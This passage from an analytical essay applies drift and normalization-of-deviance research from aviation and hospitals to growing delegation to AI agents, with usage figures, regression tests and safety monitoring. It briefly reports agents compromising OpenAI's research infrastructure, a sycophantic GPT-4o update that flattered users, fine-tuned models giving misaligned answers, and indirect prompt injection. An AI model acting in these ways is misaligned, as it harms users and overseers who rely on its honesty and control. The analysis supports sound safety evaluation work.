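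Compliance certainly eroded, but only to roughly where it had started, and the study ended before anyone could see whether it would fall further. Some staff also disagreed with the rule. One doctor objected to following a colleague's plan because doctors must make their own judgments. None of the adverse events during the study was related to missing entries. The researchers concluded that a hospital may do better not to introduce such a rule if its staff don't consider it a priority, partly because the habit of ignoring minor rules can spread to vital ones. Compliance with a rule that employees must check an AI model's output and record the check could easily erode in the same way.

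René Amalberti and colleagues explained in 2006 why hospitals tolerate deliberate departures from procedure. Most of these departures carry little risk, and they save time and please staff, so managers often accept or even encourage them. In their model, which extends Rasmussen's, a departure appears, becomes stable, and then may fade away or progress to harm. They added that frequent violations can indicate a safe system, because people can break rules only where rules exist. They advised managers to drop some constraints, encourage colleagues to correct one another and restrain the few people who are dangerous. The model is theoretical and the researchers did not count violations, but the stable phase usefully extends Rasmussen's model, and something like it appears in records from business jets.

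### Skipped checks before takeoff

On 31 May 2014, a Gulfstream jet ran off the end of a runway at Bedford, Massachusetts, killing seven people. The crew had tried to take off without releasing the gust lock, which holds the control surfaces still while an airplane is parked. They would have discovered the mistake if they had moved the controls through their full range beforehand, as the manufacturer required. They had not done the complete check on 98 percent of their previous 175 takeoffs.

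The NTSB asked the National Business Aviation Association (NBAA), a trade body, to find out how often crews skipped flight-control checks before takeoff. NBAA's *Business Aviation Compliance With Manufacturer-Required Flight-Control Checks Before Takeoff* (2016) covers 143,756 flights by 379 aircraft from 2013 to 2015. Crews left out part of the check on 15.6 percent of flights and all of it on another 2.0 percent.

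These figures did not show the rise that steady drift by crews should have produced. The combined monthly rate ranged from 13 percent in October 2014 to 22 percent in June 2013. It averaged 17.7 percent up to the NTSB's final report in September 2015 and 17.6 percent in the three months after it. Three years is a short time, though, and crews may have drifted to this level earlier.

The accident seems to have frightened some crews into doing at least part of the check. Crews skipped it entirely on 2.8 percent of flights before the accident and on an average of 1.5 percent afterward, though the rate had risen to 2.0 percent by December 2015. Incomplete checks were about as common after the accident as before.

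NBAA estimated that only 1 percent of business aircraft operators monitor their flight data. Those that do are presumably more careful than the rest, so the true rate of skipped checks may be higher.

The average also does not show how far the Bedford crew was from normal. If most crews missed part of the check now and then, the Bedford crew had gone much further than its peers, which would support the idea that drift helps explain the accident. But the average would be the same if 18 percent of crews almost never did a full check and the rest always did. Nearly 70 of the 379 aircraft would then have had crews with the same habit, and the habit alone would explain little about why this one crashed. NBAA did not publish rates for each operator, so nobody can tell from its report which possibility is closer to the truth.

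### Hand washing under electronic monitoring

NBAA recommended that more operators monitor their flights. Hospitals have similarly monitored hand washing, and the results suggest that monitoring slows the decline in compliance but doesn't stop it.

The largest study, *Motivating Process Compliance Through Individual Electronic Monitoring* (Staats, Dai and colleagues, 2015), used three and a half years of data from 71 units in 42 hospitals. Staff wore badges that recorded when they used a sanitizer dispenser. Because the units adopted the badges at different times, the researchers could separate the badges' effect from general trends. According to UCLA Anderson Review's *Hospital Hand-Washing*, dispenser use jumped from 28 to 46 times a day per bed when units adopted the badges. It kept rising for 20 months, then declined, and after three years had returned to its level in the first month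 with badges. The researchers calculated that the benefit would take ten years to disappear completely.

Nine units stopped monitoring individuals, although the dispensers continued to record use. Use in those units fell to about a fifth below its level before the program. Staats and colleagues suggest that three years of outside pressure had displaced the staff's own motivation to wash their hands. This is the clearest measured case of practice falling below its starting point, but it followed a single decision by managers to end the monitoring rather than a series of small decisions.

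The same researchers found a much faster decline in a separate study of more than 4,000 caregivers. Staff washed their hands on 43 percent of the occasions that called for it at the start of a 12-hour shift, and on 35 percent by the end. Since 43 percent was the average for the start of a shift, most of the loss must have reversed before the next one. Someone who compared the start of one shift with the end of a later one could easily mistake tiredness for drift.

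### Learning and forgetting in drug companies

Whole companies can also become more careful and then less so. Haunschild, Polidoro and Chandler (2015), in *Organizational Oscillation Between Learning and Forgetting*, built a theory from the Challenger and Columbia accidents and tested it on the companies that introduced newly approved drugs in the United States between 1997 and 2004. They included companies that had no serious error, so their test avoids selection by outcome, the main weakness of accident reconstructions.

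UT Austin News' *On Anniversary of Challenger Explosion, Study Examines Why Organizations Repeat Big Mistakes* (2016) reports that 48 of the 146 drug companies studied had at least one serious error. This could be a drug withdrawn for safety reasons, a new drug that the Food and Drug Administration refused to approve, or a new boxed warning on a label. Afterward the companies applied for fewer patents, tested their drugs more and published more articles on clinical trials, but the extra caution then faded. The researchers attribute the decline in caution to staff turnover, reorganization, new executives, pressure from investors and complacency after a long spell without errors.

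Patents and articles are only rough measures of how much a company cares about safety. A company that has dealt with a dangerous drug may reasonably run fewer safety trials, and one that has just lost a product may have less money for inventions. A refusal to approve a drug also shows that the regulator is doing its job. The pattern still fits Cook and Rasmussen's account, in which an organization's safety line moves inward after an accident and gradually outward again in quiet years. It fits less well with a single long decline toward disaster. Eight years of data are too few to show whether companies return to the same level of caution after each cycle or become slightly less cautious each time.

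### Operations that hold their standards

Some organizations seem to avoid even this cycle. In the 1980s, researchers in California began to study what they called high-reliability organizations, which do dangerous work for years with very few serious failures. Their examples were air traffic control, an electricity grid and the US Navy's aircraft carriers.

*The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization* (Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts, 1987) describes an aircraft carrier with a young, largely inexperienced crew, almost all of whom leave within about 40 months. Such turnover should encourage practical drift, since newcomers could easily learn a slightly worse version of each job and pass it on. Several practices work against this. Senior enlisted specialists move between similar ships and bring their experience, and nearly everyone aboard is both teaching and being taught. Even the lowest-ranking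 sailor on deck must stop flight operations on seeing a danger, and nobody punishes a false alarm. Turnover also helps, because new officers keep questioning procedures that a settled crew would take for granted.

The Navy also tends to change a proven method only after a unit has demonstrated and documented an improvement at sea, which is a much stricter test than the absence of accidents.

Much of what Rochlin and colleagues saw was not written down. The manuals listed known mistakes to avoid but not how to make the whole ship work, and crews had learned to handle jets and redesigned decks largely by doing it. A wide gap between written procedure and daily practice is therefore not necessarily a sign of danger, as long as people know about it and keep training one another in what they actually do.

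Carriers also face the pressures Rasmussen described. To save money, the Navy cut two weeks from one ship's workup, the training period before a deployment. The crew had to finish training during a demanding mid-ocean exercise, and the researchers thought the risk was visibly higher.

The researchers chose these organizations for their good records, so this evidence is also selected by outcome, in this case success. They watched operations closely but did not count departures from procedure over time. *Organizing for Reliability* adds that the researchers studied parts of larger organizations, such as flight operations, which may not be typical of the whole. The carrier studies show how people can resist drift, but not how often such efforts succeed.

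### How much safety was lost

Counts of skipped steps can establish the direction and speed of a change in practice. They mostly cannot show how much safety margin it cost. For the flight-control check, a simple estimate of the added risk per flight is

added risk = q · f · h

where q is the share of flights on which crews skip the check, f is the chance that the controls are locked or jammed on such a flight, and h is the chance that this then causes an accident. NBAA measured only q. Suppose, with invented figures, that f is 1 in 100,000 and h is one half. Skipping the check on 2 percent of flights then adds about one accident in 10 million flights. But crews who skip the check may also be the ones who forget the gust lock, as the Bedford crew did. If that makes f a hundred times higher on their flights, the added risk is one accident in 100,000 flights, although the measured rate of skipping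 is exactly the same.

People may also skip a rule mainly where it matters least. At Percy, plans were more complete for the first operation of the day, which was usually the most complex, so the fall in the average probably overstates the loss. But plans were less complete for unscheduled operations, where a plan might have been most useful. In aviation figures cited by de Saint Maurice and colleagues, deliberate departures made up 45 percent of aircrews' errors and violations, but only 6 percent of those departures affected the flight. Some of the rules broken without effect may have been useless, while others may protect against events too rare to have occurred during the period studied.

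### Whether drift is general

These measurements support a modest version of the theory. When people become more careful because of a new rule, a monitoring program or an accident, the improvement tends to fade unless someone keeps working to maintain it. How quickly it fades varies widely. At Percy, where nobody reinforced the rule, most of the gain disappeared within a year, while the gain from hand-washing badges was on course to last ten years. The tasks were too different for this comparison to show that monitoring slowed the decline.

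These studies give little support to the bolder claim that organizations under ordinary cost pressure migrate steadily toward an accident. Business jet crews skipped checks at a high but fairly constant rate, and drug companies became more careful after serious errors. None of the researchers recorded an ordinary organization moving past its starting point by small steps, year after year. They might have missed it, since an average can stay flat while some crews get worse and others improve or retire. Analysts could settle this for the control check by using flight recorders to follow the same crews for several years. They could then see whether individual crews slide from a full check to a partial one and then to none, or pick up a habit early and keep it.

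## Usage records: how the tasks handed to AI systems expand

Companies that run AI agents can measure how much work people hand over to the agents, because their servers log each request, how long the agent worked on it and whether anyone stepped in. These logs are the closest thing to a direct measurement of decrementalism (Dekker's term for drift by small steps) in organizations that use AI. Nearly all the published figures come from companies that sell the agents, and most of the work measured is software development.

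### Permission to act without asking

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, asks permission before each action by default, but users can turn on automatic approval. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that, among people who had signed up since 19 September 2025, use of full automatic approval rose gradually with experience, from about 20 percent of the time for those with fewer than 50 sessions to over 40 percent by 750 sessions.

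Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9 percent of turns, compared with 5 percent for people with around 10 sessions. (A turn runs from when Claude starts working to when it stops.) Anthropic thinks newcomers seldom need to interrupt because they approve each action in advance, while experienced users let Claude work and step in when something goes wrong. The higher rate is evidence against the idea that people simply give up control. But only 32 percent of interruptions in a large sample supplied missing context or a correction, and 17 percent happened because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. If experienced users interrupt for the same reasons as everyone else, they supply context or a correction in about 3 percent of turns.

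People who reach 750 sessions are unusual. To get there before Anthropic published the study in mid-February, they must have averaged about five sessions a day, including weekends. Suppose, with invented figures, that 10 percent of newcomers are enthusiasts who use automatic approval in 40 percent of sessions from their first day, and everyone else uses it in 18 percent. Newcomers would then average about 20 percent. If only the enthusiasts reached 750 sessions, the average at that point would be 40 percent, even though nobody had changed their habits.

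Anthropic also found that the median turn stayed at around 45 seconds, while the longest one in a thousand grew from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026. This growth was smooth across model releases. If better models alone had caused it, turn length should have jumped at each release. The longest turns became somewhat shorter after mid-January, as the number of users doubled.

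Later logs show a less smooth pattern. Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy* uses records from companies whose programmers work with Claude Code. The longest turns stayed at roughly 70 to 100 minutes with Claude Opus 4.6, rose above 150 minutes when people began using Opus 4.7, then settled near 90. People apparently attempted more for a while after getting a better model. But turn length is a crude measure of a task's scope. One agent ran for more than three hours because it was waiting for an automated build and test process to finish.

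### Larger jobs and new kinds of work

OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026) measures the size of a task by how long a person would need to do it. An AI model estimated these times for requests to Codex, the company's coding agent, from a random 0.1 percent of individual users. By May 2026, 70.2 percent of these users had made at least one request estimated to take a person more than an hour, and 25.6 percent had made one estimated to take more than eight hours. The eight-hour group had grown fastest since December, from a low base.

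This measure can rise because people make more requests, even if the typical task stays the same. If 1 percent of requests are worth more than eight hours, a person who makes 10 requests has about a 10 percent chance of making at least one that large, and the chance rises to 26 percent for a person who makes 30. OpenAI would need to publish the share of requests in each size band to show that the tasks themselves had grown.

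People also delegated work outside their usual jobs. At OpenAI, over a quarter of the work that staff in business functions did with Codex was engineering or coding. A manager could easily miss this expansion, because each request can be small. Legal, finance and recruiting staff made Codex their main AI tool around April 2026, and they switched much faster than the engineers had. The switch looks more like a decision to adopt a new tool than a long series of small steps.

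OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) classifies the work agents did for the company's researchers. In January 2026, the agents mostly wrote research and infrastructure code. By August they were doing more of everything, with notable growth in technical help and in monitoring training runs, though high-level planning was still a tiny share of their work. Attendance fell at several teams' in-person sessions for helping researchers troubleshoot experiments, and one team stopped holding them.

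Anthropic has published an index of how much of its AI research and development Claude performs, in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks that take researchers* (2026), Claude led 26 percent of this work in August 2026, up from under 1 percent in February. Claude counts as leading a task if it completes most of it from a broad prompt while a person supervises.

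Anthropic relied heavily on Claude to produce the index. *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, reports that the company sampled about 15,000 tasks from internal work records and messages. Claude investigated how people did each kind of task, and a separate copy of Claude rated the level of automation. The index rose about 25 points in six months. Because it uses a threshold, it can jump when many kinds of task each become slightly more automated and cross the threshold at about the same time.

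### What a slightly longer task costs

Suppose an agent gets each step of a task right 99 percent of the time. If errors are independent and one wrong step spoils the result, a task of n steps succeeds with probability 0.99^n. A team starts with 20-step tasks and makes them about a fifth longer whenever the results seem good enough.

| Steps in the task | Tasks that succeed | Drop from the previous length |
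|---|---|---|
| 20 | 81.8% | |
| 24 | 78.6% | 3.2 points |
| 29 | 74.7% | 3.9 points |
| 35 | 70.3% | 4.4 points |
| 41 | 66.2% | 4.1 points |
| 50 | 60.5% | 5.7 points |

No extension costs as much as six points, but the failure rate more than doubles, from 18 percent to almost 40.

The team would have trouble seeing any one of these drops. It would need to score about 2,400 tasks at each length to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the first drop at the usual 5 percent significance level. Comparing the 50-step tasks with the 20-step ones would take only about 70 of each. Engineers at NASA had a similar problem with O-ring damage. A team can avoid this problem with little extra work by keeping its original results and comparing every later stage with them.

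The same expansion could also be perfectly sensible. Suppose the team needs 80 percent of tasks to succeed. The longest task that meets this requirement has

n = ln(0.80) / ln(p)

steps, where p is the success rate per step. At 99 percent the limit is 22 steps, so a 20-step task leaves a margin of two steps and the first extension already goes too far. If new models raise the rate per step to 99.6 percent, the limit moves to 55 steps. Tasks of 50 steps then succeed 82 percent of the time, as the original ones did, and the margin has grown to five steps. A log of task lengths would show the same climb from 20 to 50 in both cases.

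Real agents don't follow the formula exactly. They can notice and fix their own mistakes, which makes long tasks safer than the formula implies, but long tasks may also contain harder steps.

### Rehberger's warning and the rise in success rates

In December 2025, the security researcher Johann Rehberger argued in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI* that companies were widening the role of AI systems on bad evidence. The programmer Simon Willison quotes the core of the argument in a piece with the same title (Willison, 2025). Language models do not follow instructions consistently, especially when an attacker is involved. In an indirect prompt injection, for instance, the attacker hides instructions in a web page or document that the model will read. Companies still let model output trigger consequential actions. Usually nothing goes wrong, and they relax or drop human oversight because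 "it worked last time". Rehberger concludes that they mistake the absence of a successful attack for security.

This argument applies Vaughan's account of NASA to software companies, and it is supported by the fact that a clean record is weak evidence of safety. A natural objection is that companies now have better evidence, because they can observe how often agents succeed.

Those rates have risen quickly. *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (EconoTimes, 2026) gives the main results of OpenAI's second *Research acceleration* report (November 2026), which contains its latest estimates. Between March and October, the estimated share of delegated research tasks that agents completed without human help rose from 23 to 46 percent for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 percent for tasks of four to eight hours. Even if researchers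 had delegated only the shorter tasks in March and only the longer ones in October, the success rate would have risen from 23 to 35 percent, so on these figures longer tasks did not cancel out the improvement.

OpenAI cautions that researchers may have changed what they delegate within each band. Such a change could greatly affect average success, which varies widely by type of work. Between 1 August and 18 October, agents succeeded 79 percent of the time at monitoring training runs and 25 percent at writing the code that runs finished models for users. If a team moved a fifth of all its tasks from the second type to the first, its average success would rise by about 11 points with no improvement in the model. However, a company that chooses suitable tasks for its agents is learning rather than drifting.

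The number of failures can increase even as success rates rise. The share of two-to-four-hour tasks that agents did not complete unaided fell from 77 to 54 percent, but the number of these failures still rose if researchers delegated at least 43 percent more tasks of that length. They probably did, given how quickly their use of agents grew.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports more striking results, but they are harder to interpret. Claude's success rate on the most open-ended coding tasks reached 76 percent in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. Another copy of Claude judged the sessions and counted one as successful if Claude had clearly done the job without needing corrections. If busy staff left more mistakes uncorrected, the success rate could rise even though the work had not improved. Anthropic also cites the fall in corrections as evidence that the code works,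 but this is not independent of the success rate, because both depend on how often staff correct Claude.

A test that stays the same gives better evidence, because the improvement clearly comes from the model. With each new model, Anthropic asks Claude to speed up code that trains a small AI model, and checks that the code still works. In May 2025 Claude made the code about 3 times faster on average, and by April 2026 about 52 times faster. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster.

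The reply therefore answers part of Rehberger's argument. Companies have good reason to think that agents now do ordinary work much better than they did, and some wider delegation follows from that. But success on ordinary work does not measure resistance to an attacker, who picks the inputs and can try repeatedly. An attack with a 1 percent chance of working on each attempt has a 63 percent chance of working at least once in 100 independent attempts. To answer Rehberger on security, a company would have to report how often deliberate attacks on its own agents succeed, and whether that rate falls as it gives the agents more to do.

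In July 2026, OpenAI discovered that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It temporarily shut down part of its training system and restored it with tighter restrictions. Delegation continued to grow, even though OpenAI no longer had a clean record to rely on. The median researcher used just over $600 of agent work a day in mid-August and $2,400 in October, at list prices, although a shift to more expensive models may explain part of the increase. The accident seems to have led OpenAI to restrict its agents more tightly but not to give them less work.

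### Earned trust, heavy users or drift

Better models, differences between users and drift can each produce a rising curve of delegation, and all three may be contributing at once. The case for better models is strong over a year or more, as the fixed coding test suggests, but weaker over weeks, because the longest Claude Code turns lengthened smoothly between releases. But the product was also improving during those months, and users were learning.

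Learning by users is easy to confuse with drift. The Decoder reports that, in Anthropic's analysis of one million conversations from February 2026, people got better results the longer they had used Claude. They may have learned which tasks suit it and how to describe them. Someone who has learned this can safely delegate more, even to the same model. These users may also have been better at choosing and describing tasks from the start.

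Surveys make growing trust less convincing as an explanation on its own. Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, found that 84 percent of developers use AI tools, while trust in them has fallen to 29 percent, according to figures that the investor Tunguz cites. Developers who use tools they don't trust may be responding to deadlines or what colleagues do, which is closer to Rasmussen's cost pressure. They may instead use the tools only for work they can test. The figures don't show whether the same people gave AI larger tasks as their trust fell.

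Anthropic argues that AI systems could handle longer tasks than people now give them. Its autonomy study cites an estimate by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, that Claude Opus 4.5 could complete half of tasks that take a person nearly five hours. The longest turns in Claude Code ran for only about 42 minutes. Anthropic warns that the two figures are not directly comparable, because the first measures human working time and the second measures the agent's running time.

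The more basic problem is that a 50 percent success rate is not a safety limit. Suppose task length is measured by how long a person would take, and an agent is equally likely to fail in each minute of that time. If it completes half of five-hour tasks, it will complete 90 percent of 46-minute tasks, but it will reach 99 percent only on tasks of about four minutes. The same agent may therefore leave a large safety margin at a company that can easily discard bad drafts, and none at a company that uses it to change live customer records.

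To separate the explanations, a researcher should first follow the same people while the model stays the same. If each person delegates no more in the fifth month than in the first, a rising average must come from changes in who uses the agent. If people expand their requests only after a new version arrives, better models are the likely cause. If the same person delegates more while using the same version, and the product has not changed either, learning and drift are the main candidates.

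The company can then distinguish learning from drift only by measuring the margin. It would decide in advance what success rate each kind of work needs. People other than those who delegated the work would check a random sample of finished tasks, including sessions in which nobody complained. The company would also run a fixed set of tasks of increasing length on each new model to find the length at which success falls below the required rate. Wider use of AI would be justified if delegated tasks stayed shorter than that limit, but it would be drift if they passed the limit by small, accepted steps.

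Such tests are becoming harder to build. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure. Model behavior also changes often between versions, which makes building the tests more work.

Anthropic has published one figure that could become part of such a record. According to IT之家, the company analyzed more than a billion agent decisions from August 2026 and found that its real-time monitor had blocked roughly one in 47,000. Anthropic could publish this rate each month, along with the share of work that Claude leads and the results of tests of the monitor. Without those test results, a falling rate could mean either that the agents had become safer or that the monitor was missing more.

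## Tests of AI components: unknown limits and changing behavior

Mechanics at Alaska Airlines measured the wear on a jackscrew nut in thousandths of an inch and compared it with a limit of 0.040. Their gauge was unreliable and they checked too rarely, but the measurement was sound in principle. One number described the condition of the threads, which changed only through use and at a rate engineers could estimate. Replacing a worn nut didn't alter how the rudder worked.

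An AI component has unknown limits, and its behavior can change. A model can do well on one task and badly on a similar one. Its supplier can change it between tests, and training meant to alter one behavior can alter others. These are measurable forms of what Dekker, borrowing a word from Wynne, calls "unruly" technology.

### Uneven ability

*KWBench* (2026) tests whether models notice, without a hint, what the real problem is in a piece of professional work. The top two models were Claude Opus 4.6, which passed 61 tasks, and GPT-5.4, which passed 47. Their overlap was 31.7 percent, which works out at 26 tasks passed by both out of 82 passed by at least one. GPT-5.4 passed 21 tasks that the higher-scoring model failed. If ability were a single scale and the test measured it perfectly, the stronger model would have passed everything the weaker one did, and the overlap would have been 47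 of 61 tasks, or 77 percent. Chance may explain part of the difference, but a company that chose a model by its total score would have learned little about which tasks it could safely hand over.

Broad strengths are easier to predict. *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026) estimated the abilities of several AI systems on eight dimensions and found that the systems had similar relative strengths and weaknesses, though their overall levels of ability differed. Language and factual memory were among the strongest abilities, and planning was among the weakest.

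*Bridging Foundational and Agentic Capabilities of LLMs* (2026) measured models' capability gaps on two separate sets of tasks and compared the rankings. The rankings agreed well overall, with a correlation of 0.80. For recovery from mistakes, the correlation was 0.01, and the median over 20 other ways of dividing the tasks was only 0.20. These estimates are imprecise, but if a team gives agents longer tasks because they recovered well from mistakes on earlier ones, that ability may not carry over.

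Researchers can sometimes explain the unevenness if they design the task themselves. In *Where Does Jagged Competence Come From?* (2026), a network had to predict the next board in a series, which depended partly on a sum of numbers from the current board. The network learned to compute the sums only patchily, which explained some of its wrong predictions. The researchers could trace the fault because they knew which sums the task required. With a large commercial model, people rarely know what the intermediate steps should be.

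### Changes made by the supplier

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) was an early demonstration that the behavior of rented models changes. It compared the March and June 2023 versions of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. GPT-4's accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones fell from 84 to 51 percent, while GPT-3.5 became much better at the same task. GPT-4 improved at questions that required several pieces of knowledge. Those models are now obsolete, but the problem recurred two years later.

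In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) tested how ChatGPT responds to people with delusional or conspiratorial ideas. Another AI model played the user in 56 conversations of 20 turns each. The conversations started from 14 prompts, each tried on ChatGPT-5 and the older GPT-4o, both in the ChatGPT app and through the programming interface (API) that developers use. The researchers compared their API results from October 2025 with an existing benchmark's August results for the same prompts, under the same model names. In August, ChatGPT-5 had shown roughly ten times as much harmful behavior, such as reinforcing a delusion, as helpful behavior, such as urging the user to seek support. By October the ratio had reversed. GPT-4o's results hardly changed, so a difference in testing method is an unlikely explanation for the reversal.

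The sample was small and the change was an improvement, but anyone who relied on the August test in October was wrong about how the model behaved. Results also depended on where the model was tested. GPT-4o referred users to outside help 40 times as often in the ChatGPT app as through the programming interface, which researchers normally test.

Sometimes the supplier is surprised too. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains why the company withdrew an update to GPT-4o that it had finished releasing on 25 April 2025. The new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive acts. OpenAI had not announced the update in advance because it expected the effects to be subtle. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

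The update combined several changes, including better use of memory and a new training signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened the main training signal, which had been limiting flattery. If so, the fault was emergent in the strict sense, because nobody could have found it by examining the changes separately.

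OpenAI tested the combined model before release. The model generally did well on behavior tests, and users in a small trial liked it. Some expert testers said it felt slightly off. Staff had discussed the risk of flattery for some time, but no pre-release test measured it. Like the Thiokol engineers the night before the Challenger launch, the testers had a worry they could not support with numbers. Managers chose to release the model based on the favorable figures, and later called this the wrong decision. But OpenAI began to reverse its mistake within three days. The episode is evidence of how abruptly a component can change, but only weak evidence of slow drift.

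A model can also get worse when nobody meant to change it. Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025) is its public log of an investigation into degraded answers from some Claude models. By 12 September 2025, Anthropic had found the causes and put fixes in place, and it then published an analysis of three separate faults. One of them also affected Opus 3, which was about eighteen months old. Anthropic probably wasn't retraining a model that old, so the fault was presumably in the software or machines that ran it. A customer who had chosen to stay with an old version could still have received worse answers.

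### What breaks in an upgrade

Even a successful upgrade usually makes some answers worse. Here is an invented example, in which a company runs the same 1,000 cases through an old model and its replacement:

| | New model right | New model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Old model right | 860 | 40 |
| Old model wrong | 60 | 40 |

The new model raises accuracy from 90 to 92 percent, but half of its 80 errors are in cases that the old model got right. Experienced staff have learned that they don't need to check those cases.

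*No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) confirms that average accuracy can rise while individual answers get worse. It covers five updates within model families, plus the move from Llama 2 to Llama 3, on six benchmarks. The researchers looked for a signal that would identify the worsened answers as the model produced them, but found none that worked everywhere. The new model's confidence worked best for multiple-choice questions and simpler mathematics, while comparisons between the two versions worked best for harder mathematics and code. Early results suggest that sending doubtful cases back to the old model can help, but a company can do this only while the supplier keeps that model running.

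The damage from an upgrade also depends on the customer's prompt. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) studied models that judge whether a document is relevant to a search. Replacing Gemini 2.5 Flash with version 3.5 made 4.8 percent of judgments worse with one prompt and 11.5 percent worse with another, which used a detailed rubric. A supplier cannot test an upgrade on every customer's prompts, so some of the testing falls to the customer. Returning to the old version after a successful upgrade can break more answers than the upgrade did.

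### Side effects of narrow training

Companies often adapt a model by fine-tuning it, or training it further on a small set of examples from their own field. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, summarizes the best-known evidence that this can change a model's behavior in unrelated areas. Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned a model only to write insecure code. It then gave alarming answers to unrelated questions, such as that AI should enslave humanity. The same code had little effect when the training examples presented it as teaching material.

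The size of the effect varies widely. In a later experiment that Kaplan cites, nine open models fine-tuned on insecure code gave misaligned answers 0.68 percent of the time, up from 0.07 percent. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), training on risky financial advice raised one large model's misaligned rate from zero to 40.7 percent. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that a model's internal activity before fine-tuning gave some indication of which questions it would answer badly afterward.

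Kaplan's own experiments show how a standard test can miss the change. Kaplan fine-tuned copies of two small models on different sets of medical advice. Some sets contained only correct advice, others only subtly harmful advice, and the rest a mixture of the two. One of the models reasons step by step before it answers, and even when three quarters of its training advice was harmful, its answers looked no different from those of a model trained only on correct advice. But measurements of its internal activity had shifted steadily as the harmful share rose. When Kaplan switched off the reasoning, the answers shifted too.

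Operators often shorten or disable reasoning to save time and money. A company could therefore test and approve a fine-tuned model with reasoning on, then later turn the reasoning down as a routine way to cut costs. The change would look harmless because the model itself would be the same one that had passed the test. This is the kind of cost-saving variation that Rasmussen described, and the model would then be running under conditions nobody had tested.

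So far this has been shown only in two small models, using deliberately harmful training data. Correct medical advice caused a far smaller shift, and few companies would knowingly train a model on bad advice. But Kaplan cites work in which entirely benign data weakened a model's safety training, so avoiding harmful data does not fully protect a model.

### Why a component test does not fix the limits of safe use

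Before the two fatal 737 MAX crashes, Boeing argued to regulators that a new subsystem was safe because it had performed well in a military tanker. The version in the 737 differed in important ways, and pilots were not told. In *Unsafe at any AUC*, Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) use the case to argue that AI developers confuse tested components with safe systems. (AUC is a common measure of how well a model sorts cases into two groups.) They accept that benchmarks for accuracy, bias or alignment are necessary. But a test covers only the conditions that somebody thought of, and accidents can happen even when every part meets its specification.

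One example is a model that American health providers used to choose patients for extra care. Its developers used patients' past medical costs to measure how ill they were. Black patients had lower costs than white patients with the same conditions, so the model underestimated Black patients' needs. It could still have passed a test of how accurately it predicted costs.

Much of this applies equally to a jackscrew. Whether a nut with 0.033 inch of play was safe depended on the grease and the date of the next check, and a gauge could measure neither. The comparison is consistent with the position of Kroll and colleagues, who reject the idea that AI is too novel for ordinary safety methods. They draw their lessons from disasters and do not estimate how often well-tested components cause no trouble, which is a common weakness in such evidence.

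The problem is much larger for a general-purpose model, though. Engineers could list the conditions that mattered to the nut: load, lubrication and time between checks. For the model, the list grows with every new use. Suppose a model makes errors in 1 percent of routine letters and 20 percent of complaints, and complaints are 5 percent of its work. Its overall error rate is just under 2 percent. If staff find it useful and complaints grow to a quarter of its work, the overall rate rises to 5.75 percent, even though the model hasn't changed and both of the original error rates are still correct.

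### Fixed versions and regression tests

A company can limit the uncertainty by renting a dated version of a model instead of one whose name points to whatever is newest. Kirgis and colleagues tested a model whose name ended in "latest", but they graded the conversations with a dated version of GPT-5 so that the grader would stay the same. A dated version lets the customer decide when most changes happen, although it doesn't prevent faults in the supplier's machines and the supplier will eventually retire it.

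Before it accepts a new version, the company can run a regression test, which repeats a fixed set of its own cases on both versions. In the invented upgrade above, this would produce a list of the 40 cases that had gone wrong. Some of those would be noise, since a model may answer the same question differently on a second try. Kaplan notes that Chen and colleagues found disagreement rates of 2.8 and 7.0 percent within a single version. At those rates, 28 to 70 answers in 1,000 would change without an upgrade, compared with the 100 that changed in the example. The company can measure this noise by running the old version twice before comparing it with the new one.

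Kaplan's method, which includes this check, reliably detected shifts of a few percentage points. That is precise enough for many office tasks but far too coarse for rare failures. A single total can also hide even a large shift. In Kaplan's tests, the harmful training affected some traits much more than others, and averaging across all traits would have hidden the effect.

Models are also becoming more reliable, as OpenAI's rising success rates on delegated research tasks suggest. If a company keeps its tasks the same, this increases its safety margin. But the remaining failures take more test cases to find because they are rarer.

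### Readable neurons

A more fundamental objection to calling AI unruly is that people may soon be able to inspect it. A language model contains a very large number of neurons, each of which computes a single number from its inputs. Researchers had largely given up on interpreting neurons one by one, because many respond to things that seem unrelated. The usual explanation was superposition, the idea that a network has more concepts than neurons and so uses the same neurons to represent unrelated concepts.

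In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that this was mostly a misreading. Cammarata estimates that about 90 percent of neurons in the open model Qwen3-32B have one main job, counting a neuron's positive and negative values separately, and that only 2 to 4 percent are not yet understood. Cammarata says the exact figures depend on what counts as one job and presents the essay as a working hypothesis.

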